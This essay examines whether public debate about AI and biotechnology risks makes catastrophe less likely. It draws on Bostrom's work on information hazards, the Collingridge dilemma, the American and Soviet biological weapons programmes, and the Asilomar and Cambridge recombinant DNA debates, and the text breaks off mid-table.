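# Public awareness of AI and biotechnology risks, and whether a lack of public debate makes catastrophe more likely

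## What public awareness and public debate are, and how they could change the chance of a catastrophe

Biotechnology is the use and alteration of living things for human purposes. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that normally takes human thought. Both bring large benefits but could also do harm on a very large scale. Someone might engineer a virus that spreads easily and kills many of the people it infects. An AI system might help a person make such a virus, or its makers might lose control of it. Since about 2000, some scientists and philosophers have also claimed that these technologies are more dangerous than they need to be because few people know of the risks or discuss them.

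Bostrom (2002), a philosopher at Oxford University, gave an early version of the argument for public debate. *Existential Risks* surveys the ways humanity could end and recommends more research, as well as more public awareness so that people can begin a constructive political debate about countermeasures. Bostrom reasoned that societies learned to deal with poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics by trial and error, but that nobody would be left to learn from a disaster that ended the species. People would therefore have to act on argument alone, before any disaster had demonstrated the danger, and he thought democracies would find this difficult without some public support. He was writing about an extreme case, the use of force against a country that refuses to control a dangerous technology, but the point seems to apply to milder measures too.

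The claim is true only if three separate premises are true:

- Debate makes governments or developers more likely to act.
- Their action lowers the danger.
- The attention adds less danger than the action removes.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. A civil servant may agree that pressure from voters produces laws but think the laws are useless. A biologist may want the laws but believe that newspaper stories about how to alter a virus would do more harm than the laws could prevent.

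### Awareness, concern, salience and debate

People use "public awareness" loosely to mean at least four things. In the strict sense, public awareness is the share of people who have heard of a technology or a risk, whatever they think of it. Concern is how worried people tell pollsters they are about a risk. Salience is how high they rank the issue against others, for example when they vote. Public debate is open argument about a technology in which non-experts can learn the facts and affect the decision.

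In the United States, awareness of AI and concern about its risks are widespread, but fewer people consider it very important to their vote. When Pew Research Center (2025), an American polling organisation, asked 5,023 adults how much they had heard or read about AI, 95% answered "a lot" or "a little". In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Yet AI ranked eleventh of sixteen issues in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), where 44% of registered voters called it very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy.

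It also matters what people worry about. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52% of adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Job loss has been among the main reasons for such concern since at least 2021. Voters who fear for their jobs may press for retraining or a tax on automation, neither of which would do much to reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

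Political scientists study salience, the importance voters attach to an issue, because politicians who believe voters care about an issue have more reason to expect to be judged on it. It is less clear how much salience affects votes. Off and Trastulli, in *Who prioritises what?*, report that researchers agree it affects political behaviour, but warn that the usual survey question, which asks for the most important problem, makes it hard to compare one voter with another. Leeper and Robison, in *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, conclude that the importance people say an issue has plays an insignificant role in their vote. Dennison (2019), in *A review of public issue salience*, credits research on the concept with impressive results but still finds it underspecified and at times contradictory. A rise in an issue's poll ranking is therefore fairly weak evidence that politicians will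 lose votes for neglecting it.

Public debate is harder to measure than any of these, since it depends on what people can find out and what they can change. Headlines about a secret programme don't amount to public debate, because readers cannot learn the facts. A consultation that opens after the minister has decided doesn't either, because the public can no longer change the decision. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe a common complaint that official public engagement exercises stay at the margins of policy, while the people in charge make the key commitments elsewhere and often earlier. Two hundred residents at a town meeting can have a real debate even while national awareness stays close to zero.

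### Who has to know

Public awareness of a danger is distinct from awareness among policymakers and experts. Specialists may worry about a danger for years before a minister hears of it, while ministers may learn of others from classified briefings that most scientists never see. Voters may fear something that specialists consider trivial.

Some measures need only a few informed people. The heads of a few laboratories can agree to drop an experiment, and a head of government can sometimes cancel a programme alone. Public debate probably helps more when action requires a new law, a large budget or a fight with a profitable industry. The claim that a lack of public debate makes catastrophe more likely is therefore most plausible when insiders know of a danger and will not act on it, and weak when they would have acted anyway.

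Experts can be ignorant too. In 2002 Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the habits of the dung fly than about the end of humanity. In *Information Hazards*, a catalogue of the ways true information can do harm, Bostrom (2011) suggested one reason: able researchers may avoid topics that attract cranks, to protect their reputations. Wider public interest might make such a topic respectable, or it might bring in more cranks.

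### Catastrophes, and the dangers of talking about them

Here, a catastrophe means harm on the scale of millions of deaths or worse. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The term comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper, whose definition covers all intelligent life that originated on Earth. The world wars and the great influenza epidemics were catastrophes but not existential disasters, because humanity recovered from them.

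Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines existential risks more briefly as those that "threaten the entire future of humanity". Extinction clearly qualifies, but Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it not completely clear what else does. Open questions include whether to judge such a catastrophe by how things turn out or by the prospects beforehand, and whether the loss is one of potential or of expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability). The difference between catastrophes and existential catastrophes has a practical consequence for the claim about public debate, because historians can study past examples only of the non-existential kind.

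An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information, so the term excludes harm from false rumours. Bostrom's catalogue includes both detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and general ideas, such as using a fission reaction to power a bomb. A capable team that has the idea may work out the details on its own.

He also describes a subtler form, the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a danger leads someone to pursue it. A person who wants to do harm has a huge number of possible methods and does not know which would work best. If a government and its newspapers concentrate on defence against viruses, that person learns that viruses deserve a closer look than explosives or chemicals. This shortens the search, even though the facts may all have been in public libraries for years. This form matters most for public debate because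 campaigners and journalists rarely print a genetic sequence, but they can hardly warn of a danger without drawing attention to it.

Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, since an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a book he calls rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it in the 1980s. He allows that even studying existential risk might do more harm than good. He says that one likes to believe the opposite, but his paper doesn't establish it, since it lists the harms of information without trying to weigh them against the benefits.

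### The Collingridge dilemma

No point in a technology's life is ideal for debating it, even if the debate itself adds no danger. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. Genus and Stirling quote him as saying that not enough can be known early on about a technology's harmful consequences "to warrant controlling its development", and that by the time those consequences are apparent, control "has become costly and slow".

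*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that people know little about the effects of a young technology because it is still changing, and its effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. By then, changing the technology is expensive because firms, workers and customers depend on it.

The dilemma bears on two of the premises. People who debate a technology early have a better chance of getting action, because few vested interests oppose it, but they are more likely to demand the wrong action. If they wait, they will know what to ask for but will meet more resistance.

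Collingridge thought technology could still be controlled. According to Genus and Stirling, he wanted people whom decision-makers usually exclude to have a say in the direction of technology, and he listed ways to make control easier: keep several technical options open, prefer technologies that still perform well after a mistake, prefer many small units to a few very large ones, and make experts less dogmatic. He also thought that experience of similar decisions could help people avoid big mistakes before they knew much about a new technology, which weakens the early half of the dilemma.

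Much of this advice relies on people noticing errors and correcting them. That works for a badly designed power station, but less well for a pathogen that has already spread around the world, and not at all for an existential disaster. The advice to keep options open still applies in the worst cases, because it does not require an accident to happen first.

### A worked example with invented numbers

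All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe from some technology is 5% if nobody acts and 2% if somebody does. Without a public debate the chance that somebody acts is 20%. With a debate it is 50%. To find the total chance of catastrophe, multiply each outcome by its probability and add:

- Without debate: (0.20 × 2%) + (0.80 × 5%) = 4.4%
- With debate: (0.50 × 2%) + (0.50 × 5%) = 3.5%

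Debate has removed 0.9 percentage points, about a fifth of the original danger. There is a shorter route to the same figure. Debate raised the chance of action by 30 points, action lowers the danger by 3 points, and 0.30 × 3 = 0.9. Debate therefore reduces the total danger only when

(rise in the chance of action) × (fall in danger if somebody acts) > (danger that attention adds)

If the attention adds 0.5 percentage points, the total risk is 4.0%, which is lower than it would have been without the debate, but if it adds 1.2 points, the total is 4.7%, which is higher.

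The left-hand side is a product of two factors, so the benefit is zero if either factor is zero and becomes a harm if one is negative. The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves out any danger from the attention itself.

| Invented assumption | Without debate | With debate | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4.4% | 3.5% | −0.9 |
| Action is useless: the danger stays at 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 |
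| Action is harmful: the danger rises to 6% | 5.2% | 5.5% | +0.3 |
| Debate lowers the chance of action from 20% to 10% | 4.4% | 4.7% | +0.3 |
| Action was likely anyway: debate raises it from 80% to 90% | 2.6% | 2.3% | −0.3 |

When action is useless, no benefit offsets even a small danger created by public attention. Action could also do harm. A ban may push research towards less careful people. A government may respond to a warning by starting a military research programme, and Bostrom describes how the results of such programmes leak, so that a country ends up facing its own inventions. Debate could also make action less likely, for instance by turning a measure that officials would have passed quietly into a partisan issue.

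The danger from public attention may last longer than the action that was supposed to justify it. If a later government repeals a law that attention helped to pass, hostile readers who learned of a promising idea from the same attention will still know it. The arithmetic leaves this out because it treats both the danger and the benefit as fixed.

### Why past cases cannot settle the matter alone

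Real figures from history would be better than the invented ones, but the first obstacle to getting them is that catastrophes are rare. In the example, a technology that people debated would cause no catastrophe 96.5% of the time, and one that nobody debated would cause none 95.6% of the time. We should therefore expect a debated technology to turn out safe whether or not the debate helped. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting so small a difference with a standard statistical test, a researcher would need about 7,300 technologies of each kind. There are perhaps a few dozen in history that are worth comparing.

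The other obstacle is that no one can observe how the same country would have fared in the same years without the debate. Comparing it with a technology that was not debated is a poor substitute, because debates do not start at random. People tend to argue about technologies that already look dangerous or that affect their food or their children, and officials find it easier to hide the ones with military uses. If the debated technologies turned out worse, they might have been worse to begin with. Successful warnings are especially hard to use as evidence, because a warning that prevented a disaster looks afterwards like a false alarm.

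The historical record has a further bias for existential risks. Bostrom points out, in discussing natural disasters, that nobody could be living on a planet that such a disaster had sterilised. Survivors will therefore find that they escaped every time, however great the danger was.

Cases can still test the premises one at a time. Letters and minutes may show whether a minister acted because of public pressure or had already decided. Inspectors can count the weapons removed under a treaty, or find that the signatory kept them. A defector or an archive occasionally reveals where a weapons programme got its idea. Whether a smaller stockpile makes catastrophe less likely remains a matter of judgment, and two people who agree on every fact of a case may disagree about it.

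## Biological weapons: the American programme ended in 1969 and the Soviet programme kept secret

In the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had programmes to turn disease-causing microbes into weapons. Americans could read about their country's programme, and President Richard Nixon ended it in November 1969. The Soviet programme was kept secret from the public, and at about the same time the government decided to expand it hugely, then hid the expansion for about twenty years. The contrast seems to support the claim that public debate makes a catastrophe less likely, but how strongly depends on why Nixon acted and how the two countries differed apart from openness.

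### How the American programme ended

In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground, an army test site in Utah, after the army tested a nerve agent there. Members of Congress asked questions about the tests. Seymour Hersh, an investigative reporter, wrote a book on chemical and biological warfare, which Commentary's *Deadly Weapons* reviewed with three others on the subject. Matthew Meselson, a biologist at Harvard University, encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against any future development of biological warfare, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012).

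Nixon took office in January 1969. That spring his secretary of defence, Melvin Laird, recommended an immediate review of the chemical and biological programmes, and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, asked Nixon to approve one. Both requests appear in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a list of declassified papers. Nixon later wrote in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) that nobody had done such a review for over 15 years and that the programmes had come to lack direction.

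In its report of 10 November, *US Policies on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group stressed that chemical and biological weapons differ in important ways and that policy, law and public discussion should keep them apart. Nixon met the National Security Council the following week and congressional leaders on 25 November. That day, in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its biological research to defence. He gave up much less on chemical weapons, renouncing only the first use of lethal and incapacitating ones.

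### Public pressure and military judgement

The officials had concluded that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. If that was Nixon's only reason for ending the programme, he would have ended it even without the public controversy.

However, the weapons may not have been so useless. In *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker wrote that secret American field trials had shown they could kill on a mass scale. He thought it plausible that American planners feared poorer countries would acquire them as a cheap answer to the American nuclear arsenal. On this reading, Nixon was partly sending those countries a misleading message that the weapons were not worth the effort. The two accounts are compatible, because a weapon can be very destructive and still add little to the strength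 of a country with thousands of nuclear warheads.

If Tucker is right, the government was trying to reverse an attention hazard by persuading other states to pay less attention to biological weapons. A fuller public debate would have made that harder, because it might have revealed the results of the trials. Americans in 1969 were therefore arguing about these weapons without knowing those results, which were among the most important facts.

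The public anger was also mostly about chemicals. A nerve agent had killed the sheep, and Tucker points out that the United States was under intense criticism at home and abroad for using toxic herbicides in the Vietnam War. Yet the weapons Nixon gave up entirely were biological. If he had simply been yielding to protest, he would have offered more on the chemical side. But his decision is much what we would expect if he wanted to satisfy his critics without giving up much of military value, since his own officials said he did not need biological weapons. Public pressure probably helped bring the subject to his attention, and he relied on military judgement to decide which weapons he could do without.

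The best evidence that public pressure prompted the review is its timing. Officials began it about a year after the sheep died, having gone more than 15 years without a full review. But a new administration had also taken office, and new administrations often review the programmes they inherit. The declassified requests don't show how much each factor mattered.

Meselson's part is hard to classify too. He worked in public through the petition, but he also knew Kissinger from Harvard and, according to the Nixon Foundation, met him by chance at an airport while Kissinger was looking into the question. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* includes a 13-page paper that Meselson circulated privately in September 1969. It discussed the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using chemical and biological weapons, and Nixon's decisions in November included sending that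 treaty to the Senate. Giving a paper to people near the president is a form of expert advice, and Meselson could have done it without any newspaper coverage of the sheep.

The pressure is easier to trace with toxins, the poisons that some living things produce. Nixon's November announcement did not mention them. Members of Congress pointed out the omission, Meselson circulated another private paper in January 1970, and in February Nixon extended the renunciation to cover toxins. Officials had already finished their review and announced the result, so outside criticism is the most likely reason for the change.

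### A treaty without inspectors

The US government destroyed its stocks of biological weapons by 1972, in front of American and foreign journalists, and converted the facilities, some of them to cancer research. After that, nobody could steal those weapons, release them by accident or use them in a war.

Nixon had also agreed to support a British draft treaty, according to *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, the top-secret order in which Kissinger informed the departments concerned of the president's decisions. The treaty became the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet Union opposed the British proposal at first but changed its position in 1971. American and Soviet negotiators then left the treaty weak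 by removing two of the proposal's main provisions, a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection. The Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

By then the Soviet government was already breaking the treaty. Leitenberg, a researcher at the University of Maryland, dates the approval of a massive expansion of the Soviet programme to the end of 1971, months before the signing.

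### Why Moscow expanded its programme

The Soviet programme began in 1928, so it was not a response to anything Nixon did. Around 1970, biologists were learning to move genes between organisms, and some of them told the Soviet leadership that this could produce weapons more effective than the strains found in nature.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016), a study for the National Defense University in Washington, reconstructs the decision. Because the Russian state still keeps the documents secret, Zilinskas relied mainly on memoirs by, and interviews with, scientists who had worked in the programme's civilian branch and were never cleared to know what the Politburo discussed. His account of who did what is fairly solid, but he partly inferred the leaders' motives.

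The central figure is Yuri Ovchinnikov, a talented biochemist and Communist Party member who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind Western biology, and Ovchinnikov seems to have concluded that only the military would pay to close the gap. Former colleagues said he had remarked that the Central Committee would give no money for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas acknowledges that the quotation may be apocryphal. Several of the scientists said that Ovchinnikov wanted influence and funds and had no personal interest in weapons.

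His chief ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme. Some officials in the Ministry of Defence opposed Smirnov because they thought that biological weapons solved no problem and that the country's growing nuclear strength made them unnecessary. President Nixon had received a similar conclusion from a review by several American departments. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened the Soviet officials' view, but they lost the argument in Moscow.

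Secrecy helps to explain why. Zilinskas thinks it highly likely that only a few people on the General Staff knew that a biological programme existed, let alone that Smirnov wanted to enlarge it. The enthusiasts supplied most of the information, and military intelligence habitually exaggerated American capabilities to obtain money for new weapons. Because the Convention was about to make the programme illegal, the authorities classified it even more strictly than the nuclear programme, which further reduced the number of Soviet officials who could question it.

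The result was the largest biological weapons programme any state has run. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities across three ministries and Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian enterprise. Several factories were ready to produce thousands of tons of agents within a year if the leadership expected a major war with the United States. Despite the programme's ambitions for genetic engineering, its stocks in 1990 still consisted of older, unmodified strains.

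### The release at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 km east of Moscow, died of anthrax, a bacterial disease mainly of livestock. Reports reached the Western press early in 1980. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat, while American agencies said spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city.

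Outsiders could not tell who was right. Meselson asked for years to bring independent scientists to Sverdlovsk. In 1988, two Soviet physicians came to the United States to present the official account. They said that 96 people had fallen ill from diseased animals or their meat, and that 64 of them had died. Meselson and three of his later co-authors heard the physicians and thought their account was plausible but needed more evidence.

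Meselson's team reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers had to rely on gravestones, interviews with survivors and relatives, notes that local pathologists had made at 42 autopsies, and a list of 68 dead that the Russian government used to compensate families (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*). Meselson later told a journalist that nobody turned the interviewers away and that "everybody gave them tea and cake" (Brickley, *Matthew Meselson*).

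They established the cause by asking where each patient had been during the day. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 patients they identified. Sixty of these could be placed in a narrow strip about 4 km long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five apparent exceptions helped to date the release. These men lived and worked outside the strip but had attended army reserve classes inside it, beginning on Monday 2 April, and had gone home each evening. Between that morning and the first recorded illness on 4 April, the wind blew along the strip only on the Monday. It did so in fewer than 2% of the readings for the rest of the month. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away.

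Tainted meat would not have caused cases along the path of the wind, and the autopsies showed that the dead had inhaled the spores. Meselson and colleagues counted 66 deaths. They removed three names from the official list because preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man. They could not find out what the laboratory had been doing or what went wrong.

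Secrecy probably led to more deaths in the city. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military told nobody what the outbreak was, not even the local health authorities, who might have saved more people. Doctors confirmed anthrax for themselves on 11 April, nine days after the release. At least 21 people had died by the end of that day, according to dates collected by Meselson and colleagues. Even then, much of the public health effort was wrongly aimed at meat. Officials burned meat at roadblocks and put up posters warning against uninspected meat. They also vaccinated most of the eligible adults in the affected district, but many victims had inhaled the spores two weeks or more before the vaccinations began.

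### Defectors and Yeltsin's admission

The programme continued despite the deaths and the argument abroad. Western governments learned its true size only when scientists defected. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a long 2012 history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quotes their judgement that American intelligence on the subject in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value". In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major institute, defected to Britain (in March according to Zilinskas, in late October according to Leitenberg). He described an offensive programme inside supposedly civilian laboratories. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* credits his defection and another in 1992 with revealing the programme's full extent.

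By Leitenberg's count, American and British leaders, ministers and ambassadors raised what their governments had learned with Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew of it. He was then at his weakest and had turned to hardliners for support.

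Boris Yeltsin, who succeeded Gorbachev, had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the 1979 anthrax outbreak there. In 1990 Russian newspapers began to question the official story that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, and in May 1992 one of them quoted Yeltsin as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". The same year he publicly acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme that violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Leitenberg thinks American pressure forced him to admit this.

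Yeltsin promised to abolish the programme but left the officers who ran it in their posts. Foreign aid to convert the civilian institutes gave outsiders access to them and some assurance about their work, but the Ministry of Defence never opened its three main laboratories, and talks about access had petered out by 1996. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* says that Vladimir Putin has gone back to denying that the programme existed. Revealing information about it is now a crime in Russia.

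### What the comparison can support

The different outcomes of the two programmes can't be attributed to public debate alone, because the Soviet Union also lacked a free press, independent courts and contested elections. Even if its citizens had learned of the programme, they could not have safely objected or removed the people responsible. Scientists were no better placed, since the Party approved appointments in research institutes, even those of librarians, and the state was the only source of funds. An ambitious biologist therefore had far more to gain by proposing a weapon than by signing a petition against one.

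The two countries' military positions also differed, and a country that is ahead can give up a weapon more easily. The Soviet General Staff believed around 1970 that the balance of power heavily favoured the United States, and Soviet troops had fought Chinese troops on the border in 1969.

Comparing each country with itself over time avoids some of these problems. The United States had newspapers, courts and elections throughout the years when no one reviewed its programme, so those institutions were not enough by themselves. The review came after people began to argue about the weapons. This is better evidence for the value of debate than the contrast with the Soviet Union, although the presidency had also changed, and we can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the controversy.

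In one case, Soviet officials acted on a danger without any public debate. In 1937 a scientist at the army's biological institute unknowingly infected himself with plague and travelled to Moscow, where he infected two other people. All three died. Zilinskas recounts that the Kremlin then ordered the institute out of the Moscow area because it had endangered the capital's population. Leaders who live near a danger may act on it without public pressure. But the Kremlin moved the institute rather than closing it, and the programme continued for more than a decade after the much deadlier release at Sverdlovsk.

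The Soviet sceptics mainly lacked accurate information and a fair hearing. An honest review held in secret could have provided both, so the case is stronger evidence for independent scrutiny than for public debate. But governments rarely scrutinise a secret programme unless someone outside the programme makes them, and nobody in the Soviet Union was able to do that.

### Whether American openness backfired

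Tucker (2002), in *A Farewell to Germs*, studied the causes and unintended consequences of Nixon's decision. The most troubling possible consequence is that Moscow thought the renunciation was a trick and expanded its own programme in response.

Many people in the Soviet programme were told that the American renunciation was a trick. Every former weapons scientist whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had attended KGB briefings at which officers said that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. Showing Soviet officials the evidence did not help much. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons buildings that the Americans were turning into cancer laboratories, and complained afterwards that the visit was superficial.

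American publications may have fed the suspicion. In 1970 a US Army journal printed an article that speculated about a new type of biological weapon. American military journals can publish ideas that the government has no intention of pursuing, but in the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have meant official approval. Zilinskas thinks that Soviet officers read the American one that way. Two retired Soviet generals later cited Pentagon budget documents as evidence of work on genetic weapons. Openness backfired in this limited sense, because readers used to censorship misunderstood what the Americans published.

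A secret American operation gave Moscow a better reason for distrust. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. Leitenberg writes that the National Security Council and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971 and that the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake". More openness inside the American government would probably have prevented the operation.

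Nobody knows whether the false reports changed anything. The timing makes it possible, since Ovchinnikov is said to have sent the Central Committee his proposal in 1970 or early 1971. But the Central Committee papers that Leitenberg has seen, which date from 1986 to 1992, never mention the deception. Soviet intelligence also never found a site for the supposed American programme. Zilinskas believes the heads of the intelligence services knew that the Americans had really stopped. If so, Smirnov and his allies mainly used the story of American cheating to persuade doubters, and might have found another story without it.

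The harm from the technical information that the United States released is more certain. Leitenberg describes the Pentagon as extremely careless in publishing details of its old weapons, which Soviet designers apparently copied. He finds that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed work already visible in the American programme. Few of these documents had any value for public debate, because citizens could judge whether the country should have such weapons without knowing how the army had built them. The American government reclassified many of the reports in 2001, but by then some had circulated for more than 35 years.

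## Recombinant DNA: the Asilomar conference and the Cambridge hearings, 1973 to 1978

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms and joining them. Bacteria that receive this DNA copy it whenever they divide, and may use it to make a substance such as human insulin.

While Soviet biologists secretly recommended recombinant DNA research to their leaders as a source of weapons, American biologists published their worries about it. Within three years, the debate had reached the Cambridge city council. Because it spread from specialists to laypeople in stages, we can see fairly well what each group added.

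### The letter and the moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan on a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, made the first objection privately, by telephoning Berg. Berg asked colleagues for their opinions and put off that part of the work, according to Fredrickson (1991) in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Mertz had also become uneasy, and Yi (2025) reports in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that she told Berg she would not pursue her original project.

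By June 1973 other researchers had found an enzyme that made DNA much easier to splice. Herbert Boyer told a scientific meeting in New Hampshire that he and his partners had used the enzyme to join two pieces of bacterial DNA, each of which gave resistance to a different antibiotic. On the last morning, those still there voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, asking it to study the hazards. They also agreed to publish the letter, which appeared in the journal *Science* that September.

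The Academy gave the job to Berg, whose small committee met for one day in April 1974 and announced its conclusions at a press conference on 18 July. It asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

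Specialists had done all this without pressure from voters. But they had also chosen to tell the public, and they could not control what followed.

### The conference at Asilomar

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The organizers invited people who were doing or considering the research, experts on its hazards, and others whom the session chairmen picked. Reporters could attend only if they agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

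Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent an open letter saying that these decisions "must not be made without public participation". The writers, who included molecular biologists, wanted the moratorium to continue until more people had a say. The participants received copies of the letter on the third morning but never formally discussed it. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later regretted that the organisers had brought no ecologists.

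Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons, was also missing. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) argues that he would have helped the others to understand the threat of such weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force only a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Five Soviet scientists did attend, and their spokesman said at the close that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. They may well have been unaware that their government was expanding its biological weapons programme.

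Four of the programme's five subjects were technical, and the fifth was the ethical and legal concerns that the work raised. The five did not include weapons, the genetic alteration of people or commercial ownership, although Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique three months earlier and Berg knew of it. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers on the programme, told Michigan Public (2025) that fear of the dangers had prompted the meeting, but that most participants were more excited about the research than worried.

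The lawyers, who spoke mainly on the third evening, warned the scientists that the public would insist on a say and that anyone who caused an accident might be sued. Fredrickson recalls that this made the scientists more determined to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun. The organisers stayed up that night drafting a statement, which said that most of the research could resume if each experiment had precautions to match its risk, but that some experiments should still wait. Only four or five people voted against it the next day. One was James Watson, a discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had signed the call for a moratorium but now wanted to end the moratorium without such detailed restrictions.

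A new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories the day after the conference closed.

### The guidelines of 1976

The full NIH guidelines, released on 23 June 1976, relied on physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, roughly an ordinary laboratory with careful working practices, to P4, a sealed laboratory of the kind used for the most dangerous microbes. Biological containment meant working with bacteria or viruses too weak to survive if they escaped, such as EK2, a deliberately weakened strain of *E. coli*. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, had pressed this idea at Asilomar. The guidelines required stricter combinations of the two for experiments that seemed more dangerous.

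In *Dealing With Experts*, an article in the magazine of Science for the People, Park and Thacher (1977) complained that most members of the panel that wrote the guidelines already used the technique or planned to. Private companies were also free to ignore the guidelines.

### The hearings in Cambridge

The first large public confrontation was at the University of Michigan in early 1976, where over 600 people attended a two-day forum before faculty committees approved the research. The dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further because the city had the power to stop the work.

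Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge. On 8 June a local weekly reported the plan under the headline "Biohazards at Harvard". The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing for 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* describes residents crowding into City Hall, where high-school students sang "This Land Is Your Land" before professors and deans testified. In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the moratorium by three months.

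The council also set up a citizens' panel, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In a City of Cambridge (1976) letter to the councillors, the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen its nine members. Some people had suggested a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutrals, but he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others wanted a panel of scientists, but scientists had started the dispute and he doubted he could find any who had not taken sides. He instead appointed residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a nun from a local hospital, a doctor who specialised in infections, a businessman who had been mayor, and Sheldon Krimsky, an academic who later wrote a history of the controversy. The health commissioner took the chair but gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

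None of them had done biological research. They met twice a week for about four months and operated like a jury, according to Cambridge Day, a local newspaper. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, including NIH officials, laboratory technicians, and leading advocates and radical critics of the research, and then deliberated for another 25 hours. Their task was only to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in the city.

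### What the citizens asked for

The board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead with extra precautions. The council adopted nearly all of the board's advice in the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), which passed 9–0 on 7 February. Vellucci, who had fought unsuccessfully for a ban, voted for the ordinance. The table compares the ordinance's main requirements with the federal guidelines.

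| Subject | Federal guidelines, 1976 | Cambridge ordinance, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Federally funded laboratories | Every laboratory in the city, including company ones |
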